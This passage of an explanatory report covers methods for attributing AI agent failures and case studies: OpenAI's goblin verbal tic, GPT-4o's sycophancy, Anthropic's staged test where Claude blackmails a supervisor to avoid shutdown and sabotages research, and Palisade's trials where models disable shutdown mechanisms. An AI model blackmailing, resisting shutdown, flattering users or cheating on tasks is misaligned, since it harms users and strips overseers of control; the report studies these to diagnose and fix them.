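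Resampling an early step also changes every random choice after it, so even a harmless first step appears to affect the outcome. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the last step where resampling still has an effect distinguishable from zero, and calls it the *point of commitment*.

Some failures, like the broken crates in the cold store, need two mistakes. Shah tested the method on an artificial model that fails only if two steps both go wrong. The published figures correspond to a 30% chance of error at each step. The chance of failure falls from 100% in the recorded run to 9% if both steps are drawn again, and to 30% if only the second is. The two single-step effects are therefore 0.91 and 0.70, which add up to 1.61, although the total effect is only 0.91. Each step's Shapley value is 0.455, and Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45. Shah checked the method's accuracy only on artificial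 models like this one, so it is unclear how well it works on real agents.

### Looking for a correction that works

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, use a different test of responsibility. A language model proposes $K$ small corrections to a step $s_i$, and the software reruns or predicts the rest of the run after each one. The step's *causal responsibility score* is

$$\mathrm{CRS}(s_i)=\max_{k\le K}\;\mathbb{1}\bigl[\text{the run succeeds with correction } k\bigr]$$

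A step scores 1 if at least one correction to it turns the failed run into a success, and 0 otherwise. With three corrections per step, CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) across four sets of tasks. It repaired 52.4% of failed runs in school mathematics and 21.9% in SealQA Hard, a set of difficult web-search questions. In most repaired runs, only one or two steps scored 1.

Two features of the experiment weaken the scores as evidence of blame. In the web-search tasks, a language model predicted whether a corrected run would succeed, and a manual check found that roughly one in ten of the sampled repairs was wrong. The prompts that generated the corrections also included the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Leaving the answer out lowered the repair rate on SealQA Hard by 21 percentage points, almost to zero. A correction that includes information from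 the answer can make the run succeed even if the agent did nothing wrong at the corrected step.

A repair can succeed without locating the fault. On short Python programs, CausalFlow repaired 41.2% of failures, while a simpler method that had the model revise its own answer repaired 80.3%. CausalFlow's advantage was that it made smaller changes and a developer could see which one had worked.

### The chance of success at each step

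Shen and colleagues measure how an agent's prospects change during a run. For a history $h_t$, meaning everything the agent has done and observed up to step $t$, the *prefix value* is

$$V(h_t)=\Pr(\text{success}\mid h_t,\ \text{same agent, remaining step budget})$$

An investigator estimates it by restarting the agent from that point many times and counting the successes. The drop at step $t$ and its share of the total loss are

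$$\Delta_t=V(h_{t-1})-V(h_t),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\Delta_t}{V(h_0)}$$

A failed run ends with a value of zero, so the shares add up to one. A negative share means the agent partly recovered at that step.

An imaginary team of agents has to work out how much a Sunday train trip will cost a family. The team succeeds in 75% of attempts, but this attempt failed.

| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Drop | Share of loss |
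|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.75 | | |
| 1. Planner divides up the work | 0.75 | 0 | 0% |
| 2. Browsing agent opens a crowded fares page | 0.70 | 0.05 | 6.7% |
| 3. Browsing agent notes the weekday fare | 0.10 | 0.60 | 80% |
| 4. Calculating agent adds up the cost | 0.05 | 0.05 | 6.7% |
| 5. Planner submits the total | 0 | 0.05 | 6.7% |

Step 3 is responsible for most of the loss. After it, the team succeeds only if another agent happens to check the fare.

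The investigator must estimate these chances from a limited number of restarts. Shen and colleagues compare neighbouring points with Fisher's exact test, a standard test for a difference between two success rates. The next table shows how often this test would detect the drop from 0.70 to 0.10 at their 5% significance level, and how precisely the restarts would measure the size of the drop.

| Restarts from each point | Chance of detecting the drop | Approximate 95% margin on its size |
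|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66% | ±0.38 |
| 16 | 97% | ±0.27 |
| 32 | Over 99% | ±0.19 |

With 8 restarts from each point, a drop from 6 successes before step 3 to 1 after it would pass the test, but a drop from 5 to 1 would not. Sixteen restarts are enough to trust that the drop at step 3 is real. The drop at step 2 is so small that detecting it with 80% probability would take nearly 1,000 restarts from each point.

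The other methods can give different answers for the same run. Resampling step 4 gives the team a 10% chance of success, and resampling step 5 gives it a 5% chance. With 20 restarts per step, Shah's rule would usually select step 3, because the later effects would be too small to distinguish from zero. It would usually select step 5 with 200 restarts. The point of commitment can move later as restarts are added, unless the investigator decides in advance how small an effect to ignore.

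CausalFlow's score depends on the number of attempts in a similar way. Suppose its corrections worked no better than sampling the step again. With three attempts per step, steps 1 and 2 would each score 1 about 98% of the time and step 3 about 97%, although hardly anything was lost before step 3. Step 4 would score 1 about 27% of the time with three attempts and 96% with thirty. Correcting any one of many steps may rescue a run, and the score doesn't distinguish those steps from the one that put the run in danger.

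Prefix values have their own bias when two mistakes jointly cause a failure, because following the order of the run puts more of the blame on the later mistake. In Shah's artificial model, the chance of success starts at 0.91, falls to 0.70 after the first mistake and reaches zero after the second. The first mistake therefore gets 23% of the blame and the second gets 77%, although the two steps play identical roles and the Shapley value splits the loss equally between them.

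### What restarts found in coding runs

Shen and colleagues applied their method to a single coding agent rather than a team. They ran the agent, which was built on Qwen3.6-27B, eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They studied 47 failed runs on tasks that the agent solved in two to six of its eight attempts, restarting each run an average of 331 times.

In 17 of the runs, a single drop in the chance of success accounted for at least half of the loss. In the other 30, the chance fell gradually over several steps, so no single step was mainly responsible. The largest drop typically came a little over a quarter of the way through the run, often before the agent had changed any code. In one task involving the plotting library Matplotlib, the agent searched for files at step 6 and focused on the wrong part of the program. Of the restarts from before that step, 9 of 32 succeeded,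 but none from after it did.

Four OpenAI models also read the logs and marked the first mistake. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. This comparison is a little unfair to the models, because they were asked for the first mistake, not the one with the largest drop. The measured location of the largest drop is also uncertain. In simulations based on the estimated curves, the full procedure found the exact step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time.

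A more direct comparison doesn't require locating the largest drop in the agent's chance of success. Shen and colleagues restarted the agent just before and just after 95 of the steps that the models had marked, and measured no drop at 64 of them. They also measured no drop at 5 of the 10 steps they tested from the human engineer's labels. An action can therefore look like a mistake in the log without making the agent less likely to succeed.

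The measurements could also improve results. Shen and colleagues calculated that starting over once a new attempt was clearly more likely to succeed would raise the success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%. Starting over at the steps marked by the four models would lower it by 3 to 8 points, partly because the newest models also marked mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. In a real test of 240 new attempts, 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% if the agent had continued. But finding when to start over took hundreds of restarts per run, so a working system would need to estimate this with much less computation.

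### When a restart is not the same run

A restart is informative only if it recreates the situation the agent was in. Shen and colleagues reran the recorded commands and compared the results at every step, discarding any run that did not match. They could reconstruct 70 of the 94 runs they tried.

A restored state may not reproduce the original run even when its files match. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random. They restored each state several times and continued with a fixed script instead of a language model, which could have added variation. The restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states. They differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time.

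The saved states did not include the position of the random-number generator, so each copy had a different series of tool failures from the original run. Saving that position made every copy match the original. Comparing the copies only with each other would not have revealed the fault, and neither would checking the final grades, which were all the same.

An investigator can estimate a success rate with new random numbers if they follow the same distribution as the original ones. Finding out what would have happened in one particular run requires the original numbers, as with the sepsis patients. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, add that hidden state, irreversible actions and changing outside services can make it impossible to restart a run from its log alone. For example, a sent email or a deleted customer record is hard to undo for a test.

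The investigator must also decide whether to restore the agent's environment, its history, or both. Suppose an agent deletes a file by mistake and later fails. Removing the mistake from the history while leaving the file missing tests only the effect of what the agent remembers. Restoring the file as well tests the whole effect of the mistake. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a test in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from a correct copy of the program, but only 36.5% when they inherited the results of their earlier work.

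### From the step to its source

Blame also depends on which agent resumes the run. In the train example, a more careful team might recheck every fare and still have a 65% chance of success after step 3, so the same action would barely lower its chances. Shen and colleagues define the prefix value relative to one agent because they want to know where that agent lost the task. Blame depends on how many steps the agent has left, too. When they gave restarted agents the full step budget in 10 runs, the largest drop in prefix value stayed within three steps of its earlier position in only 6 of them.

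On some tasks there is no losing step to find, because the agent's chance of success is close to zero at the start and no later step can lower it much. The coding agent failed all eight attempts at 28 of the 150 tasks, and a smaller agent, built on Qwen3.5-9B, failed all eight at 65. Some of these tasks may be faulty, like the ones OpenAI found in its audit of the same benchmark.

Even a well-measured drop doesn't show what caused the bad decision. The browsing agent in the example might have noted the weekday fare because its training data contained few fare tables, because its reward favoured quick answers, or because it was instructed to report the first price it found. Every restart uses the same trained model, so restarts can't distinguish between the first two explanations. That requires retraining, as with the cold-store robot. A developer can test the third more easily by editing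 the instructions and running the agent again.

Google's Ambient Quality Agent, or AQuA, supports this kind of test on agents already in use. It analyses their sessions, checks which failures recur, and looks for root causes in a saved copy of the deployed source code. InfoQ's *Google Open Sources Ambient Quality Agent (AQuA)* (2026) describes a replay of 32 sessions after developers changed an agent's prompts. The agent bypassed seat selection in 2 sessions, down from 15, and omitted dietary preferences in none, down from 7.

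If the sessions are independent, drops this large are unlikely to be due to chance, so they are good evidence that the old prompts contributed to the failures. But 32 sessions are too few to show how often rarer problems remain. The result also doesn't rule out a fault in training, because a differently trained model might have offered seat selection under the old prompts. For decisions with larger consequences, such as changing a published result or holding an organisation responsible, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends treating an automated diagnosis as a proposal that a named person must approve.

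## Tracing ChatGPT's goblins to one reward signal

Restarts can't separate a bad reward from bad training data, but the company that trained the model can also examine its training records. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such an investigation into a minor fault in the company's language models, which kept using goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors.

### From a word count to a personality setting

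The investigation began in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include both in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

Those percentages don't show how common the words were, and OpenAI was not especially alarmed. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) define a verbal tic as a recurrent expression only weakly connected to what the conversation needs, and they warn that frequency alone cannot identify one. The word "goblin", for example, may be sensible in an answer to a question about folklore. When OpenAI later looked for other creatures, it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the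 habit, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise, and this time OpenAI found that the word was especially common under one of ChatGPT's personality settings. Each setting adds text to the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. The "Nerdy" setting told the model to be playful and to avoid taking itself too seriously. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Per response, the word was about 78 times as common with the setting as without it:

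$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78$$

This counts against the simplest rival explanation, that goblins had become popular on the internet and the models were following the trend. OpenAI points out that a broad trend should have spread more evenly across the settings.

OpenAI began to suspect the training that taught its models to follow personality instructions. A prompt that asks for playful language might lead a model to mention goblins without any fault in training, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask more questions about fantasy games. But neither explains why the word "goblin" became more common from one release to the next, unless the prompt or the users changed too.

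### Comparing answers to the same task

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers that its models had written during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards. It compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. For a reward $R$ and a task $x$, the quantity of interest is

$$u_R(x)=\bar R(x,\text{with the word})-\bar R(x,\text{without the word})$$

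where $\bar R$ is the average score. Keeping the task the same rules out the possibility that creature words merely appeared in tasks where every answer scored well. One signal stood out, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. It scored answers with the creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited.

There must have been at least 21 datasets, because no smaller number gives a share that rounds to 76.2%. If the reward were neutral and the datasets independent, a split this uneven would occur less than 3% of the time. A chance result is more likely if Codex checked many rewards and picked the most striking one. The percentage also doesn't show how much higher the scores were.

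The comparison is a version of the scoring test that pointed to the reward when the boat circled for points. But answers with goblins probably differ from the others in more than one word. They may be more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show in *RATE* how such differences can mislead. They added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then scored all the reviews with a reward model. A simple comparison of average scores made the model appear to penalise opening vowels, when the errors had lowered the scores.

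A language model could rewrite each answer without the goblin, so that developers could compare the scores of the two versions. But rewriting tends to change other things, for example by correcting typing errors. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite the text twice. For an answer $y$ that mentions a goblin, they would calculate

$$\delta=R\bigl(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\bigr)-R\bigl(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\bigr)$$

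Here $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ is the answer rewritten without the goblin, and the outer $\mathrm{Re}(\cdot,1)$ puts a goblin back. Both versions have passed through the rewriter, so its unintended changes cancel on average, provided that they don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and that their effect on the score doesn't depend on the goblin. In the test with opening vowels, the method correctly found an effect near zero.

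OpenAI does not report a test like this, but its diagnosis can still be right. Training reinforces whole answers, so a word that merely accompanies high scores will become more common too. Whether the reward favours the word itself or a style that uses it matters more for the repair. If the reward favours a style in which creatures are common, penalising the word "goblin" may only make other creatures, such as trolls, more common. OpenAI found a variety of creatures, which suggests that the reward favoured more than two particular words.

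Other research links word habits to rewards. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on human feedback use certain words considerably more than models without that training, and that people prefer texts containing many of these words. But a reward can only amplify a word the model already produces sometimes, so the Nerdy reward doesn't explain why the model mentioned goblins in the first place.

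### The spread to other personalities

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was in use, but a third of the mentions of goblins appeared without it. OpenAI tracked how often the model used creature words during training and found that the rate increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. It concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to responses without the prompt.

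A single change in the network could produce this pattern. Suppose training raises the log-odds of using the word by the same amount $c$ under every prompt. If $p$ is the old probability and $p'$ the new one, then

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{c}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For a rare word, $p'$ is roughly $e^{c}p$. With $e^{c}=3$, a rate of 1% under the Nerdy prompt would rise to 2.9%, and a rate of 0.01% without the prompt would rise to 0.03%.

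The two rates rose together, so the habit was not confined to the Nerdy prompt. But they would also have risen together if another reward, or the training examples, had promoted creature words under every prompt.

In an outside experiment, how far the habit spread to other prompts depended on the system prompt used in training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught small models to mention goblins through *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate example answers. When the examples came with the opening of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly confined to that prompt. The mention rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under it than the average under other prompts. When the examples came with "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. One model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under the training prompt and 39.4% under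 the others.

Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default character that influences its answers under every prompt. Training under a prompt close to the default changes that character, so the habit spreads to other prompts. Earlier training can have the same effect, as the table shows. The figures are averages over three later prompts.

| Training on goblin answers | Mentions under the later prompt | Average under other prompts |
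|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Later prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then later prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

OpenAI's models are much larger, and they learned from a reward rather than from examples alone. In a separate reinforcement-learning experiment, Zhao and colleagues found that a way of cheating on coding tasks did spread beyond the programmer's prompt used in training. It appeared in 49.8% of answers under that prompt and in 42% to 55% under three other prompts, so direct transfer from the Nerdy reward is plausible. But the table suggests that a habit spreads much further if the model also learns it from general examples, and OpenAI's models had such examples.

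### How the reward fault became a data fault

The Nerdy reward favoured playful answers, some of which contained the word "goblin", so the model used the word more often. OpenAI reuses some of its models' answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and training on the ones that mentioned goblins made the word more common still. After that, correcting the reward is not enough, because training on those examples also reinforces the habit.

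GPT-5.5 is the evidence for this loop, in which a faulty reward for earlier models led to faulty training data for a later one. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". ChatGPT never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet creature words were more common in its responses than in GPT-5.4's non-Nerdy responses.

It is less clear how many of GPT-5.5's goblins came from those examples. The model started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected it directly.

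OpenAI has since filtered creature words out of its training data, but a word filter may not always be enough. One method in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) has a model with a chosen trait answer general questions, then deletes every answer that mentions or hints at the trait. Training another model on the remaining answers can still pass on the trait. Methods of this kind worked better for simple preferences, such as a favourite animal, than for more open-ended behaviour.

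Reading the data may not reveal the problem either. Ye and colleagues showed machine-learning researchers 64 datasets and asked them to predict a behaviour each would cause. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right in 86%, so automated review of training data may be more useful than human review.

### What each repair changed

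OpenAI's repairs acted on three different components.

| Repair | Component | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Retire the Nerdy personality in March 2026 | Scaffold | Ends the responses where goblins were most common |
| Remove the reward that favoured creature words | Reward | Stops later training from reinforcing the habit |
| Filter creature words from training data | Training data | Gives later models fewer examples to imitate |
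| Tell GPT-5.5 in Codex to avoid creatures | Scaffold | Suppresses the habit without retraining |

Willison (2026) quotes the Codex instruction, which bans talk of goblins and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. The instruction left the model's weights unchanged, and OpenAI published a command for running Codex without it. Retiring the Nerdy personality didn't change the weights either. Goblin mentions fell afterwards in GPT-5.4 Thinking, which confirms that the personality's prompt mattered but doesn't test the reward's effect.

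Developers could also penalize any change in the model's answers under its default prompt during training, as Zhao and colleagues did. In the model trained with the helpful-assistant prompt, the penalty cut the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly to 61.0%. The penalty would confine a habit like this to the Nerdy personality, though users of that personality would still see it.

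### The retraining OpenAI did not report

OpenAI does not report retraining a model with only the Nerdy reward removed. The paired comparison shows that this reward favoured creature words, and the parallel rise shows that the words spread during the same training. Together they make it very likely that the reward contributed to the habit, but they don't show how much.

Retraining without the reward signal, with everything else held fixed, would directly measure how much the signal contributed. If creature words then stopped increasing both with and without the Nerdy prompt, the signal caused both increases. If they stopped increasing only with the prompt, something else caused the increase in responses without it.

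Retraining a model like GPT-5.5 once would not be enough to separate the effects of the reward and the reused examples, because either could sustain the habit without the other. That would take four training runs, one for each combination of keeping or removing the reward and the examples, as with the cold-store robot. OpenAI instead fixed both for its later models, so even if the goblins disappeared, it would not be clear which fix had mattered more. This was a reasonable choice for a harmless habit, since the reward had little purpose once Nerdy was gone and removing it cost much less than four training runs.

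### The flattering GPT-4o update

A year earlier, OpenAI had traced a more serious fault to its rewards, though with less evidence. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's first, short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), identified a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not report retraining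 the model to test the changes separately.

Research supports the suspicion about user ratings. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which answers that matched a user's stated view often got higher preference ratings. In experiments with 2,405 people, answers that validated participants made them less willing to repair personal conflicts, yet participants preferred and trusted the assistants that gave those answers.

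This helps explain why OpenAI's tests missed the fault. Before the launch, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. The company's standard evaluations also looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

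By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Because the rollback reversed the whole update, it could remove the fault but could not show whether the thumbs-up reward alone had caused it. The goblins had built up over several releases, so no single rollback would have removed them as neatly.

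The commentary *the goblins are the paperclips* argues that people noticed the goblins only because the fault appeared as a single noun, which a text search can find. A reward fault could instead change how often an agent uses a tool or how it formats its answers. Sycophancy has no single word to count either, so OpenAI began adding tests for it to its release process. The company also committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems, even when user tests looked good.

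## Explaining Claude's blackmail in a staged test

The goblins and the flattery turned up in ordinary conversations, but in 2025 Anthropic found a more serious fault in its Claude models through a staged test designed to elicit harmful behaviour. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the test, in which the model could read invented emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

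Models from other developers behaved similarly. Claude Opus 4 had the highest blackmail rate of any Claude model, at 96%, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the scenario was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people", particularly policymakers. The emails therefore supply a motive, a secret and a deadline, as the opening of a thriller would, which matters when explaining what the model did.

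### Three explanations

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for the cause at Anthropic. They started with three hypotheses:

- Claude's safety training had unintentionally rewarded this kind of behaviour.
- Other parts of its training, such as training for useful skills, had generalised badly.
- Safety training had left a gap, so the model fell back on what it had learned in *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict internet text.

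Anthropic's researchers now think a gap in Claude 4's safety training was largely responsible for the blackmail. They suspected a gap because training records showed that the great majority of this training consisted of chats, with no examples of the model using tools to act on its own. In the test, Claude was acting as an agent with access to an email account.

If safety training had rewarded blackmail, more of that training should have made blackmail more common. When Anthropic gave a smaller model a scaled-down version of its later training, focused on safety data, the rate of misbehaviour fell slightly and soon levelled off. This is evidence against a faulty safety reward, but the run mostly left out skills training, so it doesn't test the hypothesis about that training.

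In another Anthropic experiment, run for a different purpose, Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned a freshly pretrained model only on a generic set of chats. The model blackmailed in about 65% of trials without any reinforcement learning of its own, so reinforcement learning on skills is probably not needed to produce the behaviour. One weakness in this evidence is that the chats came from one of Anthropic's production runs and could have passed on the behaviour, since Ye and colleagues showed that a model can pick up a trait from data that never mention it.

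### Renaming the AI

In a related test, Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 an opportunity to sabotage cancer research and varied the AI's name in the scenario. The model misbehaved much more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude, although the rate under Claude was still quite high.

The researchers explain the renaming result by arguing that safety training had shaped a character called Claude, and that under another name the model was more likely to treat the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continue it as an AI in such a story would. Another possible explanation is that the name Claude makes the model quicker to suspect that Anthropic is testing it. The researchers report the renaming result only for the sabotage scenario, so it is only indirect evidence about the blackmail.

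### Refusals, reasons and advice

Kutasov and colleagues tried to fill the gap directly. They generated scenarios much like the tests, sampled the model's own responses, and kept about 10,000 in which it resisted the temptation. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these responses helped surprisingly little.

They then generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to respect established rules, and deleted these instructions before training. The model again refused in every example, but now it usually explained its ethical reasons. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour over three staged tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

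| Added training data | Approximate size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Refusals | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals with reasons | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| Refusals with reasons | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users, before final rewriting | 3 million tokens | 19% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The AI faces no temptation in the advice data. A user with an ethical dilemma asks what to do, and the model gives a thoughtful answer. As the final step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave. Training on these answers matched the best result from training on refusals, with about 1/28 as much data, and did better on a broader assessment of the model's behaviour.

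These results fit the gap hypothesis imperfectly. Adding the missing situation to the training data largely repaired the failure in CoinRun, but here it removed only about a third of the misbehaviour. This may be partly because the refusals were the model's own, so they mostly repeated what it already did in 78% of cases. The advice data nearly eliminated the misbehaviour without including the missing situation, but only after the rewriting. Claude seems to have lacked good examples of ethical reasoning more than examples of agents under temptation.

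One experiment does support the idea that situations were also missing from training. Kutasov and colleagues took simple chat exercises from safety training, added descriptions of tools, and made the system prompts more varied. Although the tools were never useful for the task, the model's behaviour in the staged tests improved somewhat faster during training.

A low score can also come from training too close to the test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the artificial scenarios, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training relied on the broader methods. Anthropic reports that Claude models have not blackmailed in the test since Haiku 4.5. Haiku 4.5 was also trained on the artificial scenarios, though, so its perfect score is weak evidence that training fixed the behavior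 more generally.

### Changing what the model expects of an AI

If the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, changing the pretraining data should change its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by continuing a model's pretraining with documents written by other models. Some were blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts about Claude's constitution. Others were stories about AIs that behaved well, none of them written with blackmail in mind. The model then received the same generic chat training as the comparison model.

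With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Adding more documents kept helping up to 350 million tokens, the largest amount tested. The researchers are unsure which feature of the stories matters. They wrote many of the stories to show good mental health, such as setting boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations, but acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work as well.

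The researchers tested whether later training would erase these gains. They prepared four versions of a small model, three of them trained on the constitution documents, and gave all four the same reinforcement learning. The versions that behaved better before this training still behaved better afterward, and even the version not trained on the documents improved.

Kutasov and colleagues take this as evidence against both other hypotheses. It is good evidence that the safety rewards were not encouraging the behaviour, but the reinforcement learning used only exercises aimed at harmlessness, so it could not show the effect of training on coding or other skills. They describe the appropriate test for cases where a particular training exercise is suspected, which is to train the model with and without it.

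### Whether a working remedy reveals the cause

A fix can suppress a behavior by counteracting its cause without removing it. OpenAI's instruction to avoid mentioning creatures suppressed GPT-5.5's mentions of goblins in Codex, but nobody would say that the lack of such an instruction had caused them.

A simple model shows how little the success of a remedy reveals. Let $p$ be the rate of misbehaviour, and suppose that each influence adds to its log-odds:

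$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a+b+c-d$$

The contributions of pretraining, the safety rewards and all other training are $a$, $b$ and $c$, and $d$ is the effect of the remedy. Refusals with reasons lowered the rate from 22% to 3%, which takes the log-odds from −1.27 to −3.48. The experiment therefore gives $d\approx2.21$ and $a+b+c\approx-1.27$. It doesn't determine how the total divides among $a$, $b$ and $c$, so the same remedy would have worked equally well against a faulty reward.

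The cause of the blackmail became a public dispute when Anthropic announced its results on social media. The company wrote that it believed the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The essay *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* argues that the research barely tests this claim. *Hyperstition* here means that writing about misbehaving AI helps cause AI to misbehave.

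The discussion of the essay offers two other theories that fit the same data. The model may have been playing a disgruntled employee, a role it knew from stories about people blackmailing other people, in a plot whose details make sense only if somebody uses the secret. Or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak drive for power. In either case, many positive stories could have overwhelmed the tendency.

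One reply is that why Claude blackmailed and how to stop it are separate questions. On this view, the advice data are mainly evidence about how to stop it. The stories are also evidence about the cause, because they show that a model's expectations from pretraining still affect its behaviour after later training. That makes pretraining a plausible source of the blackmail, but it doesn't show that stories about evil AI in particular were responsible.

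Removing the suspected cause is a stronger test. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. A word filter removed most of this text from one model's data, which cut about 9% of all documents. Two other models had the ordinary data plus about 1% of artificial documents, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other. Each model then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. The artificial documents covered the scenarios in the first column of results but not those in the second.

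| Pretraining data | Bad choices, covered scenarios | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the text about AI lowered the rate of bad choices by 14 points, to 31%, in the covered scenarios, so this text was one cause but not the only one. Adding documents about good AIs while keeping all the suspect text lowered the rate by 36 points. Judging the suspect text's effect by this larger drop would greatly overestimate it.

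The experiment is only indirect evidence about Claude's blackmail. The models were small and answered questions with two options. Random choice would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may partly reflect random answering. The filter also removed much neutral text about AI as well as text about AI villains. After all four models had the same further training, the one pretrained on documents about good AIs still did best. The one pretrained on extra documents about bad AIs did better than the ordinary model, perhaps because early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to train away. More text about evil AI in pretraining therefore does not always produce a worse finished model.

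### The dispute over models that resisted shutdown

A similar argument had already arisen over a simpler test, in which researchers changed the instructions instead of the training. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), from Palisade Research, reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Each model worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, it learned that requesting the next problem would shut it down. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism and carried on.

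Thorstad reports that three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they had no instruction to allow it. Putting that instruction in the user's message cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, and some resisted in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction.

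Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined the behaviour in 2025, at first with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and its written reasoning included attempts to work out which instruction took priority. Sometimes the reasoning raised the possibility that getting round the shutdown was the real puzzle. The team rewrote the instructions to say that shutdown took precedence and to explain how to comply. Gemini then complied in all 1,000 trials, even when the team added that a newer model would replace it. The same wording worked for o3 and o4-mini. All three models also complied when the shutdown came after they had finished the task. The team concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than a drive to survive, though it did not rule out such a drive.

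Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed to find a survival drive and that they also thought the models were mostly trying to complete the task. But they had found that some models still resisted shutdown when told that it took precedence, and they argued that one can nearly always find a prompt that removes a given behaviour. Others pointed out that a model might recognise that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any task, yet give more weight to a clear order. Such a model would pass DeepMind's test but might still resist shutdown where no instruction applied.

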